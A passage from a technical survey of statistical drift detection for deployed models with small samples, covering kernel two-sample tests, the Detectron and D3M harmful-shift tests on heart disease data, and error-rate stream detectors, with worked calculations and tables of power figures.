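It is less clear how far these results apply to tables. With 784 pixels, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test to 0.00006, so with 100 images per sample, the KS test detects drift only if the gap between the cumulative curves is at least about 0.32. The required gap is 0.27 for a table with 30 columns and 0.25 for the ten class scores in the experiment. Part of the scores' lead over raw pixels therefore came from having fewer tests to correct for, and that advantage is smaller in a table. A credit model has only one score, though, so the required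 gap is just 0.19.

### How irrelevant columns weaken a joint test

A joint test can lose power on wide tables, because each unchanged column adds noise to the distances between rows. Many researchers had believed that kernel tests worked well with many columns, a belief that Reddi and colleagues traced partly to how people built their simulations. Some simulations shifted every column by the same amount, so each added column brought more evidence of drift, and power barely fell. Reddi and colleagues proposed holding the total evidence fixed as columns are added, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For normally distributed columns, this means shifting one column and adding others that stay the same.

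With d independent normal columns, one of which has shifted by δ standard deviations, and the median rule for the bandwidth, they found that

MMD² ≈ δ² / (e(d + 2))

where e is about 2.718. The signal therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d, and no other bandwidth does much better. For columns with heavier tails, a Laplace kernel with the median rule did far worse, and the signal shrank exponentially. The noise in the estimate also gets smaller as columns are added, so a smaller MMD need not mean lower power, but in their simulations power fell with every bandwidth they tried.

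We can estimate roughly how much this matters at a hundred rows. With a wide kernel and standardized columns, MMD is close to the squared distance between the two samples' averages. The next table gives the power of a test on that distance, and of separate z-tests on each column with a Bonferroni correction, for 100 rows in each sample. The total shift is 0.5 standard deviations, either all in one column or spread evenly, which with 14 columns means 0.13 in each.

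| Columns | Joint test, either kind of shift | Separate tests, one column shifted | Separate tests, shift spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 79% | 84% | 58% |
| 14 | 59% | 75% | 29% |
| 30 | 42% | 67% | 17% |
| 100 | 22% | 54% | 9% |

Testing each column separately is better when one column is likely to break at a time, as when a clinic replaces one instrument. A joint test is better when many small changes happen at once, as after a move into a new market. With either approach, unneeded columns reduce power, and removing them before looking at the new data has no drawback.

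Reducing the number of dimensions also helped in *Failing Loudly*. With 100 images, MMD detected 28% of shifts on raw pixels and 43% after Rabanser and colleagues compressed each image to 32 numbers with an untrained neural network.

### Newer kernel tests

Rabanser's MMD test used one kernel with the median bandwidth, which can fail badly when the change is on a much smaller scale than the typical distance between rows. Aggregated tests use many bandwidths instead. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) describes one of them, MMDAgg, which raises an alarm if any of its single-kernel tests does, using stricter cut-offs to allow for the number of tests. MMDAgg needs no training, so every row can be used for testing.

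*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) compares such tests on a harder version of the lender's problem. The data have two columns and nine clusters of rows, arranged in a three-by-three grid. In the reference sample, the columns are uncorrelated within each cluster. In the current sample, they have correlations of −0.67 to −0.87 in four clusters and 0.67 to 0.87 in four others. Each column's distribution stays the same, and the overall correlation stays at zero. The paper also proposes a new test, which builds a gradual path from one sample to the other and checks whether the path looks the same in reverse. The table gives the power of each test by the number of rows in each sample.

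| Test | 90 rows | 180 rows | 360 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues' test | 14% | 53% | 100% |
| MMDAgg | 12% | 41% | 94% |
| MMD-FUSE (another aggregated test) | 15% | 40% | 93% |
| Random-forest classifier | 6% | 18% | 56% |
| MMD, median bandwidth | 5% | 5% | 6% |

With 360 rows, the aggregated tests perform very well, but the median-bandwidth test is still no better than chance because its kernel is so wide that it blurs the clusters together. With 90 rows, even the best of these tests misses the change about 85% of the time, although the correlations within clusters have changed greatly.

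A broader comparison also favours aggregation. Rolke (2026), in *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data*, ran 50 comparisons of continuous data with 200 rows in each sample and two or five columns. MMD with ten bandwidths had the highest average power. In the 17 two-column comparisons where only the relationship between the columns changed, its power averaged 92%, against 88% for a chi-squared test on a five-by-five grid. Rolke chose each change so that the best test would have a power of 80–90%, so the percentages rank the tests but do not show what 200 rows can detect in practice. A lender worried about one particular pair of columns could use the chi-squared test, which is easy to run and explain on a small grid. At a hundred rows, a three-by-three grid is safer than five-by-five, which would leave an average of four rows per cell.

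### A label-free detector for credit-card data volumes

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector designed at American Express for very large datasets. It divides the training, reference and current data into batches of 100 rows, measures the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a current batch, and applies a paired t-test to the differences. Each sample had 5,000 or 10,000 rows, so the results are little evidence of how well the detector works on a current sample of a hundred.

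Tan and colleagues gave every method they compared the same computing budget, which limited the permutation tests to 76 or 100 new rows. The data had 100 simulated normal columns. MMD with a permutation test detected the change 16% of the time when every column's mean moved by 0.04 standard deviations, and 8–14% of the time when every pair of columns gained a correlation of 0.05 to 0.08. The permutation tests did well only on the largest change in variance, a 10% increase in every column. The test using the Wasserstein distance detected that change 91% of the time and the one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence 96%, but MMD detected it only 11% of the time. Even with 87,900 rows, the KS test detected the change in correlations at most 9% of the time, as expected of a test that looks at single columns.

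A hundred rows held enough information to detect these changes, despite the low detection rates. If 100 independent columns each rise by 0.04 standard deviations, the row total rises by 0.4 of its standard deviation. A z-test on the totals, with the same 200 reference rows and 100 current rows as the MMD test, would detect this about 90% of the time. A correlation of 0.05 between every pair of columns makes the variance of the total six times as large, which a comparison of variances would detect almost every time. These simple tests succeed because all the columns move together. If half had risen and half had fallen, the changes would have cancelled out in the total. General tests have low power at a hundred rows largely because they must allow for every possible direction of change.

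### Evidence from tables

There is less evidence on tables than on images, and few of the results on tables concern a hundred rows. In Singh's census simulation, MMD never detected the shift in age, which fits the calculation above for a single shifted column.

Pullu and colleagues tested concept drift on synthetic tables with two to nine columns, in which the features kept their distribution and only their relation to the outcome changed. They added the outcome as an extra column so that the drift changed the joint distribution, which a joint test can detect. MMD and tests on random combinations of columns detected the drift in all five families of tables, while the KS test on each column, including the outcome, missed it completely in two of them. However, their samples had thousands of rows, and the method needs outcomes for the current data.

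A live table at Trendyol, a Turkish online shop, included identifier columns, and the KS test raised an alarm in every window, with or without drift. Customer and order numbers often increase over time, so an analyst should leave them out of any drift test.

Kernel tests also require the analyst to rescale the columns, because distances between rows depend on units. English and colleagues divide each column by its median gap between pairs of rows. This works for continuous columns but fails for yes/no columns, where about half or more of all pairs agree, so the median gap is usually zero. Dividing by the standard deviation avoids this problem but gives rare categories a lot of weight.

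None of these studies measures how often joint tests detect a range of realistic shifts in real tables with a hundred new rows. Without that evidence, a small team will probably gain more from adding a few well-chosen columns to its existing tests than from switching to a kernel test. The lender could monitor the difference between standardized loan size and income as a fifteenth column. This would lower the Bonferroni threshold only from 0.0036 to 0.0033. Comparing variances on the new column would catch the flipped correlation almost every time.

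## Heart disease patients from other hospitals: finding harmful shift with 10 to 100 cases

A monitor can use the deployed model to look more narrowly than the general tests do, for shift that could make the model's predictions wrong. If several models fit the training data equally well but make different predictions for the new cases, the training data are not enough to determine which predictions are right, and the deployed model may well be wrong about those cases.

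*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a test built on this idea, and evaluates it on as few as ten patients. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea into D3M, which needs no training data once the model is in use. Both papers come from Rahul Krishnan's group at the University of Toronto.

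### The heart disease data

Both papers use UCI Heart Disease, a public dataset from the 1980s covering 920 patients from Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and Long Beach, California. The model uses nine columns, including age, sex, type of chest pain, cholesterol and maximum heart rate, to predict whether a patient has heart disease. Ginsberg and colleagues used the 597 patients from Cleveland and Hungary as the normal population and the 323 from Switzerland and Long Beach as the shifted one.

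The shift makes the models' predictions much worse. A boosted decision tree model had an AUC of 0.88 on unseen patients from the original hospitals and 0.70 on patients from the new ones. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A small neural network's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.42.

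The shift is also very large. By the UCI repository's counts, 41% of the patients from Cleveland and Hungary had heart disease, compared with 82% of those from Switzerland and Long Beach. The average maximum heart rate is about 144 beats a minute in the first group and 122 in the second, a gap of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Every Swiss record lists cholesterol as zero, which means the value is missing. Ginsberg and colleagues filled in missing values with software estimates, so a test may partly detect differences in record-keeping.

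Both papers treat this as covariate shift, which is doubtful because the disease rate doubles and one model does worse than guessing. Some of the harm may come from a change in P(Y|X), which no test on unlabelled data can detect directly. In that case, an alarm on these data would be correct, but covariate shift would explain only part of the harm.

### Training models to disagree

Suppose a hospital has 20 new patients without diagnoses. Detectron works as follows:

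1. Label each new patient with the opposite of the deployed model's prediction.
2. Train another model of the same type on the original training patients, with their true labels, plus the 20 new ones with reversed labels. Each new patient has a weight of 1/21, so reversing all 20 predictions is worth less than getting one training patient right.
3. Stop training early if performance on held-back patients from the original hospitals drops by more than 5%.
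4. Set aside the new patients on whom the two models now disagree, and train another model to disagree on the rest. Continue for up to five models.
5. Calculate the disagreement rate, which is the share of the 20 patients on whom at least one of these models disagrees with the deployed one.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 on 100 random samples of 20 unseen patients from the original hospitals. Raise an alarm if the new patients' rate is higher than 95% of these.

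If many training patients resemble a new patient, a model can reverse its prediction for the new patient only by misclassifying some of them, which the weights discourage. When hardly any are similar, the model can reverse the prediction with almost no effect on its training accuracy. A high disagreement rate therefore suggests that the training data contain few patients like the new ones.

A second version of the test uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For each patient, it averages the probabilities from the deployed model and the new models and computes the entropy of that average. An average of 50% has the highest possible entropy, 0.69, while an average of 95% has an entropy of 0.20. A KS test then compares the new patients' entropies with those from the calibration samples. Entropy retains more information than a count of disagreements because it changes when a model's probability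 moves from 95% to 60% without crossing 50%.

### Why Detectron does not split the sample

Ginsberg and colleagues prove that splitting the new patients into training and testing halves, as a domain classifier does, can detect covariate shift, but they reject this approach for small samples.

Suppose two models normally disagree on 10% of patients, and on 30% after a shift. With 20 patients, a test at the 5% significance level raises an alarm at five or more disagreements and detects the shift 76% of the time. With ten patients, it raises an alarm at four or more and detects the shift 35% of the time.

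Detectron therefore trains and measures on the same patients. This inflates the disagreement rate, since a flexible model can memorize a few reversed labels, but the same procedure inflates the rate for the calibration samples too. Training for too long makes the test useless. In an experiment on photographs, the disagreement rate eventually reached 100% for both shifted and unshifted images. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when the rate on unshifted data is about 50%.

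### Results with 10, 20 and 50 patients

The table shows how often each test detected the hospital shift at the 5% level in 100 random samples. The previous section covered the domain classifier and black-box shift detection, which tests the model's scores. A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained from different random starting points. Relative Mahalanobis distance measures how far a patient lies from the training data.

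| Test | 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Domain classifier | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 11% | 36% | 66% |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 13% | 32% | 64% |
| Black-box shift detection | 13% | 22% | 46% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9% | 12% | 27% |

The entropy version clearly performs best at 10 and 20 patients. Ginsberg and colleagues report that the domain classifier matches it at about 40 patients, and that the deep ensemble, Mahalanobis distance and black-box detection do so at about 100. At 50 patients, the domain classifier outperforms the disagreement version. Each figure has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The results date from 2022 and cover only one shift between two groups of hospitals, since every sample of new patients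 came from the same 323 people.

The comparison used boosted trees for Detectron and the domain classifier but a small neural network for the other methods. It also left out the simplest alternative, testing each column separately. With 120 reference patients and a Bonferroni correction for nine columns, a z-test would detect a shift of 0.9 standard deviations in one column about half the time with 10 patients, about 85% of the time with 20 and nearly always with 50. The gap in maximum heart rate is also about 0.9 standard deviations. Some of the Long Beach heart rates are missing, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that ordinary column tests would have done about as well as Detectron on these data.

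Detectron could still be the better choice for a shift spread over many columns, or if it does not flag harmless shifts. Ginsberg and colleagues did not test whether it flags harmless shifts in tabular data, because every shift in their comparison was harmful.

### Calibration with 120 reference patients

Detectron's false-alarm rate depends on the calibration samples being typical of unshifted data. Ginsberg and colleagues drew these samples from a pool of only about 120 unseen patients from the original hospitals. Two samples of 50 from this pool share about 21 patients on average, and two samples of 100 share at least 80. The calibration results therefore vary less than results from new patients would, which makes the alarm threshold too low.

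If the disagreement rate behaves roughly like an average over patients, and no calibration sample contains the same patient twice, then a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them about 7% of the time with 10 new patients, 8% with 20, 15% with 50 and 31% with 100. So the results for 10 and 20 patients are fairly reliable, but those for 50 and above probably overstate the power of the tests. The rival methods have the same problem, because Ginsberg and colleagues calibrated them in a similar way.

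A threshold based on 100 calibration runs is also uncertain. Even with an unlimited supply of reference patients, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. More runs would reduce this uncertainty quickly, since one of the tree models trains in less than five seconds, but they would not make up for a small reference pool. A hospital would need at least several hundred unseen reference patients, and preferably a thousand or more, before trusting a 5% threshold for samples of 100.

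### D3M: monitoring without the training data

Detectron trains its new models on the original training data, so those data must stay available for as long as the monitor runs. That can be a problem for patient records that a hospital may not share or keep. D3M avoids it by using a neural network with a Bayesian last layer, which produces a range of plausible scores for each patient instead of a single score. For a sample of 20, the procedure is:

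1. Take 20 patients from held-back data that represent normal conditions.
2. For each patient, draw one plausible score, convert it into a probability of disease, and draw a yes/no prediction with that probability.
3. Calculate the share of the 20 patients whose drawn prediction differs from the model's usual one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 five thousand times and keep the highest share.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 a thousand times, and set the alarm threshold at the level that only 10% of the results exceed.

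When 20 new patients arrive, D3M runs steps 2 to 4 on them and raises an alarm if the result reaches the threshold. It needs only the model and the stored threshold.

Because D3M draws each patient's prediction separately, its result depends mostly on how confident the model is. If the model is 90% sure about each of 20 patients, the highest share of disagreements in 5,000 draws will be about 8 out of 20. If it is 70% sure, the highest share will be about 14. So D3M is close to a test of whether the model has become less confident on average, and it could miss a harmful shift that leaves the model wrongly confident.

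On the heart data, D3M's detection rates were erratic. The table gives the average over ten training runs and the standard deviation between runs.

| New patients | Detection rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 19 points |
| 20 | 25% | 28 points |
| 50 | 69% | 33 points |
| 100 | 93% | 10 points |
| 200 | 99% | 1 point |

The rate is lower with 20 patients than with 10, probably because of noise between runs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues acknowledge that D3M is noisier than the other methods on this benchmark and sensitive to its settings.

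Their comparison with other methods also favours D3M. They ran D3M at a significance level of 10%, but the figures they list for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. They list the disagreement version of Detectron but leave out the stronger entropy version. They chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifts, which a hospital could not do without an example of the shift. They also discarded training runs whose false-alarm rate on unshifted data exceeded 10%, although a hospital could do the same with its own reference data.

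On these data, D3M is no more powerful than Detectron at 10 to 50 patients. Its practical advantage is that it needs no stored records or retraining once the model is in use.

### Deaths in seven hospitals

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues also tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from the general medicine wards of seven hospitals. The model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, using about 900 features such as diagnoses and the first 48 hours of laboratory results and vital signs. Each test used 200 patients.

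In one experiment, the model was trained on older admissions and tested on successive half-years up to the end of 2021. The share of patients who died varied between 3.0% and 4.5%, and the model's performance barely changed. D3M raised few alarms, while some other methods raised many more. This is the best evidence that D3M can avoid false alarms when real records change harmlessly, although it comes from one model and one set of hospitals.

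In the other experiment, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52, 0.8% of whom died, and tested it on samples in which 20% to 100% of patients came from a group over 85, 7.8% of whom died. The model's performance fell as the share of older patients rose, and D3M detected the shift about as well as the strongest alternatives. However, this was an easy test because even at the 20% mixture, 40 of the 200 patients were more than 30 years older than anyone in the training data, which is easy to see from the age column.

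A monitor that doesn't use outcomes could help even though these outcomes arrive within two weeks. With a death rate of 3% to 4.5%, 200 patients would include only six to nine deaths, too few to check the model's performance reliably.

### Does disagreement mean harm?

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues prove that when the deployed model makes more errors on new patients, a model that fits the training data well can disagree with it more often on those patients. The proof assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed and that the type of model is flexible enough to represent the true relation between features and outcome. A model of that relation would fit the training data well and disagree with the deployed model exactly where the deployed model is wrong, so the two would disagree more often as the deployed model's errors increased.

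They also try to prove the reverse, that greater disagreement implies harm, but the proof requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new data. This cannot happen, because that distance is the largest possible change in the probability of any event, and disagreement between two given models is an event. Greater disagreement is a reason to check for harm but does not prove it.

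The requirement for a flexible model matters most in credit. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated problem in which a curve separates the two classes. When they allowed only straight-line models, every model that fitted the training data made the same predictions on distant new points, so there was no disagreement to detect even when the predictions were wrong. A scorecard based on logistic regression has the same weakness. Thousands of training loans with a handful of attributes determine its coefficients closely, so similar scorecards will agree on unusual applicants even if all of them are wrong. A more flexible monitoring model would help, but it would respond to shifts that matter less to the scorecard.

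*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes a different weakness in Detectron, which appears when there are more than two possible outcomes. With a yes/no outcome, the new model can disagree with the deployed model in only one way. With five outcomes it can disagree in four ways, and Detectron's training objective pushes it to spread its probability evenly over all four. Suppose a certain kind of patient has a total weight of 1 in the training data and 2 in the new data, so disagreeing is the better choice. The new model then gives the deployed model's prediction a probability of 1/3 and each alternative 1/6. The deployed model's prediction is still the most likely one, so the two models agree.

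Marchant and colleagues propose an objective that only lowers the probability of the deployed model's prediction, without constraining how the rest is divided among the other classes. They say this guarantees the right result, but the even split of 1/6 each is still among its best solutions, so the claim looks too strong. The new objective still worked better in practice. They reran the heart disease experiment 500 times with the original five levels of severity and measured how often the test ranked a shifted sample above an unshifted one. For 10, 20 and 50 patients, the original objective scored 0.82, 0.91 and 0.995, while the new one scored 0.91, 0.98 and 1.00.

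This rerun, by a team at the University of Melbourne, is independent evidence that ten patients are enough to learn something about the hospital shift. It didn't include other kinds of test, so it doesn't show that Detectron is better than simpler methods. The flaw in the objective doesn't affect models with a yes/no outcome, such as default, because the two objectives are identical for these models.

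Disagreement looks worse against simpler tests in Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 study of TabPFN, the pretrained network for tables. Their detector briefly adjusts the network's final layers to reverse its predictions on the new cases while keeping it accurate on a labelled set, and raises an alarm if this is unusually easy. On the heart data, with batches of 128 patients, it detected the shift 71% of the time, while three tests that compare features without checking whether the shift is harmful (MMD, H-divergence and Mahalanobis distance) detected it every time.

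The same three tests did badly when shifts were harmless. On Adult Income, accuracy was nine points higher on the new data than on the old, yet all three raised an alarm every time, while the disagreement detector never did. Across the study's seven harmless shifts, MMD raised no alarm 17% of the time on average, compared with about half for the disagreement detector. The disagreement detector's advantage over feature tests in that study was therefore fewer unnecessary alarms.

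Disagreement can also help a hospital decide which patients to check after an alarm. In Ginsberg and colleagues' photograph experiment, the deployed model's accuracy on the remaining images rose as Detectron set aside images on which the models disagreed, so the deployed model was more likely to have misclassified the images set aside. A clinic with 20 new patients and time to confirm five diagnoses could start with the patients whose predictions were easiest to reverse. It should also check a few chosen at random, because the error rate among the easiest to reverse will be higher than the rate among all 20.

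## Concept drift in labelled data streams

Detectron and D3M test for harm without using outcomes. Once outcomes arrive, the model's owner can compare them with the predictions and detect concept drift even if the features have not changed. Most research on this setting treats the data as a stream, in which cases arrive one at a time, the model predicts each one, and the true outcome, or label, follows. The most common detectors track the model's error rate and raise an alarm when it increases.

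### Three test streams

Researchers can grade a detector only if they know when the data changed, which they rarely do with real data, so many use artificial streams. In the SEA stream, each case has three features drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, and the case is positive if the first two add up to no more than a threshold. Moving the threshold creates the drift. For example, moving it from 8 to 9 changes the label of 8.5% of cases without changing the distribution of the features, so this is pure concept drift.

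Each case in the STAGGER stream is an object with a size, a colour and a shape, and the drift replaces the rule that decides which objects are positive. Gama, Medas and colleagues use a version with three rules in *Learning with Drift Detection*: small red objects are positive at first, then objects that are green or circular, then medium or large ones. The first change of rule relabels nine of the 12 possible kinds of object, so STAGGER is a much easier test than SEA.

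INSECTS, described in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020), uses real recordings of mosquitoes flying through a light beam. Each recording has 33 features, such as wing-beat frequency, from which the model must predict the mosquito's sex and which of three species it belongs to. Temperature changes how fast the insects beat their wings, so the researchers ordered the recordings by temperature and then removed that column. One version has 52,848 cases and five sudden changes at known points, the last two only 828 cases apart. As with the industry column in the loan example, keeping the temperature column would turn much of this concept drift into covariate shift.

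### DDM, worked by hand

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in 2004, treats the model's mistakes as a series of biased coin flips. After i labelled cases, p_i is the share the model got wrong, and its standard error is

s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

While the data distribution stays the same, the error rate p_i should settle or fall. DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p_i and its standard deviation s_i when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2·s_min and an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3·s_min. Both require at least 30 cases. After an alarm, the owner trains a new model on the cases since the warning.

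Suppose a model gets every tenth case wrong for 100 cases, and then every fifth case. The lowest value of p_i + s_i comes at case 39, after three errors, when p_i is 7.7% and s_i is 4.3%. The warning limit, p_i + 2s_i at that case, is therefore 16.2%, and the alarm limit is 20.5%.

| Labelled cases | Errors so far | p_i | s_i | p_i + s_i | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 3 | 7.7% | 4.3% | 12.0% | Minimum stored |
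| 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% | Normal; error rate then doubles |
| 150 | 20 | 13.3% | 2.8% | 16.1% | Normal |
| 155 | 21 | 13.5% | 2.7% | 16.3% | First warning |
| 200 | 30 | 15.0% | 2.5% | 17.5% | Warning |

After 100 cases at the higher error rate, DDM has given a warning but no alarm, because p_i is an average over all cases since the start and the 100 cases before the change dilute the later errors. This sequence never triggers an alarm, since the sum p_i + s_i peaks at 20.4%, just below the limit. If DDM had stored its minimum at case 99, where the sum was only 0.02 percentage points higher, the alarm would have come 115 cases after the change. Counting errors in the 100 new cases, with an alarm at 16 or more, would catch a doubling of the error rate like this one about 87% of the time.

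Errors do not come at regular intervals, so in short sequences the detection delay depends heavily on chance. In an example in GitHub's *Concept Drift Detection with DDM*, the error rate rises from about 10% to about 30% after 100 cases, and the alarm comes 15 cases later. If the errors had been evenly spaced, the alarm would have come about 60 cases after the change.

Chance also causes false alarms, especially for accurate models. If a model makes no errors in its first 30 cases, p_min and s_min are both zero, so the alarm limit is zero too and DDM raises an alarm no later than the next error. The probability of no errors in the first 30 cases is 4% if the error rate is 10%, and 55% if it is 2%.

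### ADWIN and Page–Hinkley

ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced, keeps a window of recent results. It tries many ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁, and compares the two error rates. If they differ by more than a limit ε at any split, ADWIN raises an alarm and drops the oldest cases. The usual limit is

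ε = √(2vL/h) + 2L/(3h)

Here v is the variance of the results in the window, 1/h = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, and L = ln(2·ln(n)/δ) for a window of n cases. The setting δ, usually 0.002, controls false alarms. With 100 cases at a 10% error rate followed by 100 at 20%, L is 8.6 and ε is 0.32. The error rates differ by 0.10, which is less than ε, so there is no alarm. With these sample sizes, the error rate would have to rise to nearly 50% to trigger one.

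The Page–Hinkley test adds up how far each result lies above the average so far. With x_i = 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, and x̄_i the mean up to case i, the sum is

m_i = m_{i−1} + (x_i − x̄_i − δ)

The test raises an alarm when the sum m_i exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than λ. The small allowance δ makes the sum tend to fall when there is no drift. CapyMOA, a Python library for data streams, sets δ = 0.005 and λ = 50 by default, while Menelaus, another library, sets λ = 20. In the worked example, the 100 new cases raise the sum by only about 7.

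How quickly each of the three detectors responds depends on how many normal cases came before the change. The next table gives the number of cases each needs after the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, again with evenly spaced errors.

| Normal cases before the change | DDM | ADWIN | Page–Hinkley (λ = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| 1,000 | 225 | About 450 | About 690 |
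| 10,000 | 630 | About 290 | About 530 |

ADWIN and Page–Hinkley detect drift faster with a longer history because it gives them a more reliable baseline. DDM detects drift more slowly as the history grows from 1,000 to 10,000 cases, because more old cases dilute the new ones.

### How the detectors compare

Oda ran these detectors on SEA, STAGGER, a pure covariate shift and a stream without drift. Each stream had 20,000 cases, with any change coming after case 10,000. Ten random seeds per stream gave 40 runs. EDDM is a variant of DDM that measures the distance between errors, and D3 is a domain classifier that uses only the features. The last row shows Oda's own monitor.

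| Detector | False-alarm rate | Missed changes | Delay when detected (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on SEA | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| EDDM | 100% | – | – |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3 | 0% | 100% of concept drifts | 1,000 |
| Two-axis monitor | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

The 80% given earlier for DDM applies only to the streams without drift, while the 65% in the table probably covers all 40 runs, including the normal cases before each change. Page–Hinkley looks like the best of the older detectors, but the threshold that removed its false alarms also made it miss every SEA change.

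Other comparisons rank the same detectors differently. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) found that DDM and ADWIN gave the fewest false alarms on streams without drift, and that Page–Hinkley also performed well. Cerqueira and colleagues, who injected changes into seven real datasets, ranked Page–Hinkley among the worst whatever its settings, and STEPD near the top after tuning. In the 2023 comparison, STEPD raised many false alarms. Souza and colleagues show that the ranking can depend on the choice of datasets. On one set of three datasets, a model paired with DDM beat the same model paired with CUSUM, the older method from which Page–Hinkley derives. On another set the two were about equal, and on a third CUSUM won. Oda and the 2023 comparison clearly agree only that EDDM raises far too many alarms.

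Error-based detectors also raised alarms on Oda's pure covariate shift, because a rise in errors does not identify its cause. Oda counts this as a wrong diagnosis because these detectors usually trigger retraining, though their output does not specify the type of drift. The alarm is correct for an owner who only wants to know whether the model is getting worse, but retraining in response wastes labels in this case.

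D3 had the opposite weakness. It found the covariate shift after 1,000 cases but missed every SEA and STAGGER change, because it cannot detect changes that leave the feature distribution the same. Cerqueira and colleagues independently found the same pattern. Their features-only detector ranked first of 14 when they shuffled the order of the columns and close to last when they relabelled a class.

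### Telling concept drift from covariate shift

With outcomes available, it is possible to separate the two kinds of drift. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, sets out the method behind the two-axis monitor. It pools equal numbers of reference and recent cases and trains two domain classifiers on them, one using only the features X and the other using the features and the outcome Y. The measure of their success is the cross-entropy (CE), the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. Pure guessing scores ln 2, or 0.693, and lower is better. With Z for the sample a case came from, the two axes are

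covariate axis = ln 2 − CE(Z | X)

functional axis = CE(Z | X) − CE(Z | X, Y)

The covariate axis measures how well the features alone separate old cases from new, and the functional axis measures how much adding the outcome improves that separation. If P(Y|X) has not changed, then among cases with the same features, the outcome does not help identify which sample a case came from, so the functional axis is zero however severe the covariate shift. Ideal classifiers would give these values for the lender's loan book.

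| Change | Covariate axis | Functional axis |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (low-income share rises to 80%) | 0.051 | 0 |
| Concept drift (default rates rise by 5 points) | 0 | 0.005 |
| Label shift (defaults double) | 0.0002 | 0.005 |

The monitor reports concept drift when the functional axis is clearly above zero, and covariate shift when only the covariate axis is. If the features separate the two samples almost perfectly, it reports that they are incomparable, because the two axes cannot add up to more than ln 2 and a small functional value would then not rule out concept drift. At the five INSECTS change points, the covariate axis was 0.26–0.31 and the functional axis 0.13–0.24. The monitor also found nearly the same relation between features and outcome in three of the six segments, which matches the return of earlier temperatures.

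The monitor's perfect score may overstate its performance. Oda designed the method, chose the streams and ran the comparison. Oda also tested the most similar rival, a monitor called WATCH, using a re-implementation and five seeds instead of ten. No false alarms in 40 runs is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 9% per run.

Drift is also far easier to detect in the test streams than in a loan book. When the features fully determine the outcome and their distribution does not change, the functional axis equals ln 2 times the share of relabelled cases. That gives 0.52 for the first STAGGER change and 0.06 for moving the SEA threshold from 8 to 9, before adding label noise. The lender's concept drift scores 0.005, because defaults are mostly unpredictable even for someone who knows the true rates. An ideal comparison of default rates within each income group, using 100 old loans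 and 100 new ones, would detect this drift about 24% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 460 loans in each sample.

With 14 columns and 200 rows in total, a logistic regression on the features alone would have a cross-entropy on fresh cases roughly 0.04 above that of an ideal classifier. Adding the outcome and its interactions would raise that gap to roughly 0.075, so the functional axis would come out at about −0.03 instead of 0.005. Oda proves that errors in the classifier with outcomes can only lower the result, so at this size the method is more likely to miss a change than to raise a false alarm. The estimation error shrinks to the size of the lender's signal at about 1,400 rows in total. The smallest sample Oda tried in the companion paper had 250 cases, against 8,000 on the other side.

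The functional axis also cannot detect concept drift until outcomes are available. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 and then 2,000 cases, the delay in detecting concept drift rose by the same amounts, from 1,300 cases to 2,300 and 3,300. The late labels did not affect detection of covariate shift, because that axis does not use them.

### Does the verdict depend on the window?

Every method so far compares newer cases with older ones, so someone must choose where the older ones end. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that this makes drift detection ill-posed. Their example is a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Cutting the window in the middle gives two halves that average about 2.5 and 7.5, so the measured change is half the real one. Cutting near either end describes that end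 accurately but averages over most of the climb in the other window. The data do not show where to cut, and with a real stream nobody can check afterwards whether an alarm was right. Better accuracy after retraining does not prove that it was, since retraining on recent cases often helps even without drift.

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of its first 200 labelled cases and on 20% of the next 100, with the errors evenly spaced. Whether a z-test for two proportions finds a significant difference depends on which windows of cases are compared.

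| Older cases | Newer cases | Error rates | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | 12% and 20% | 0.13 |
| 200 | 100 | 10% and 20% | 0.016 |
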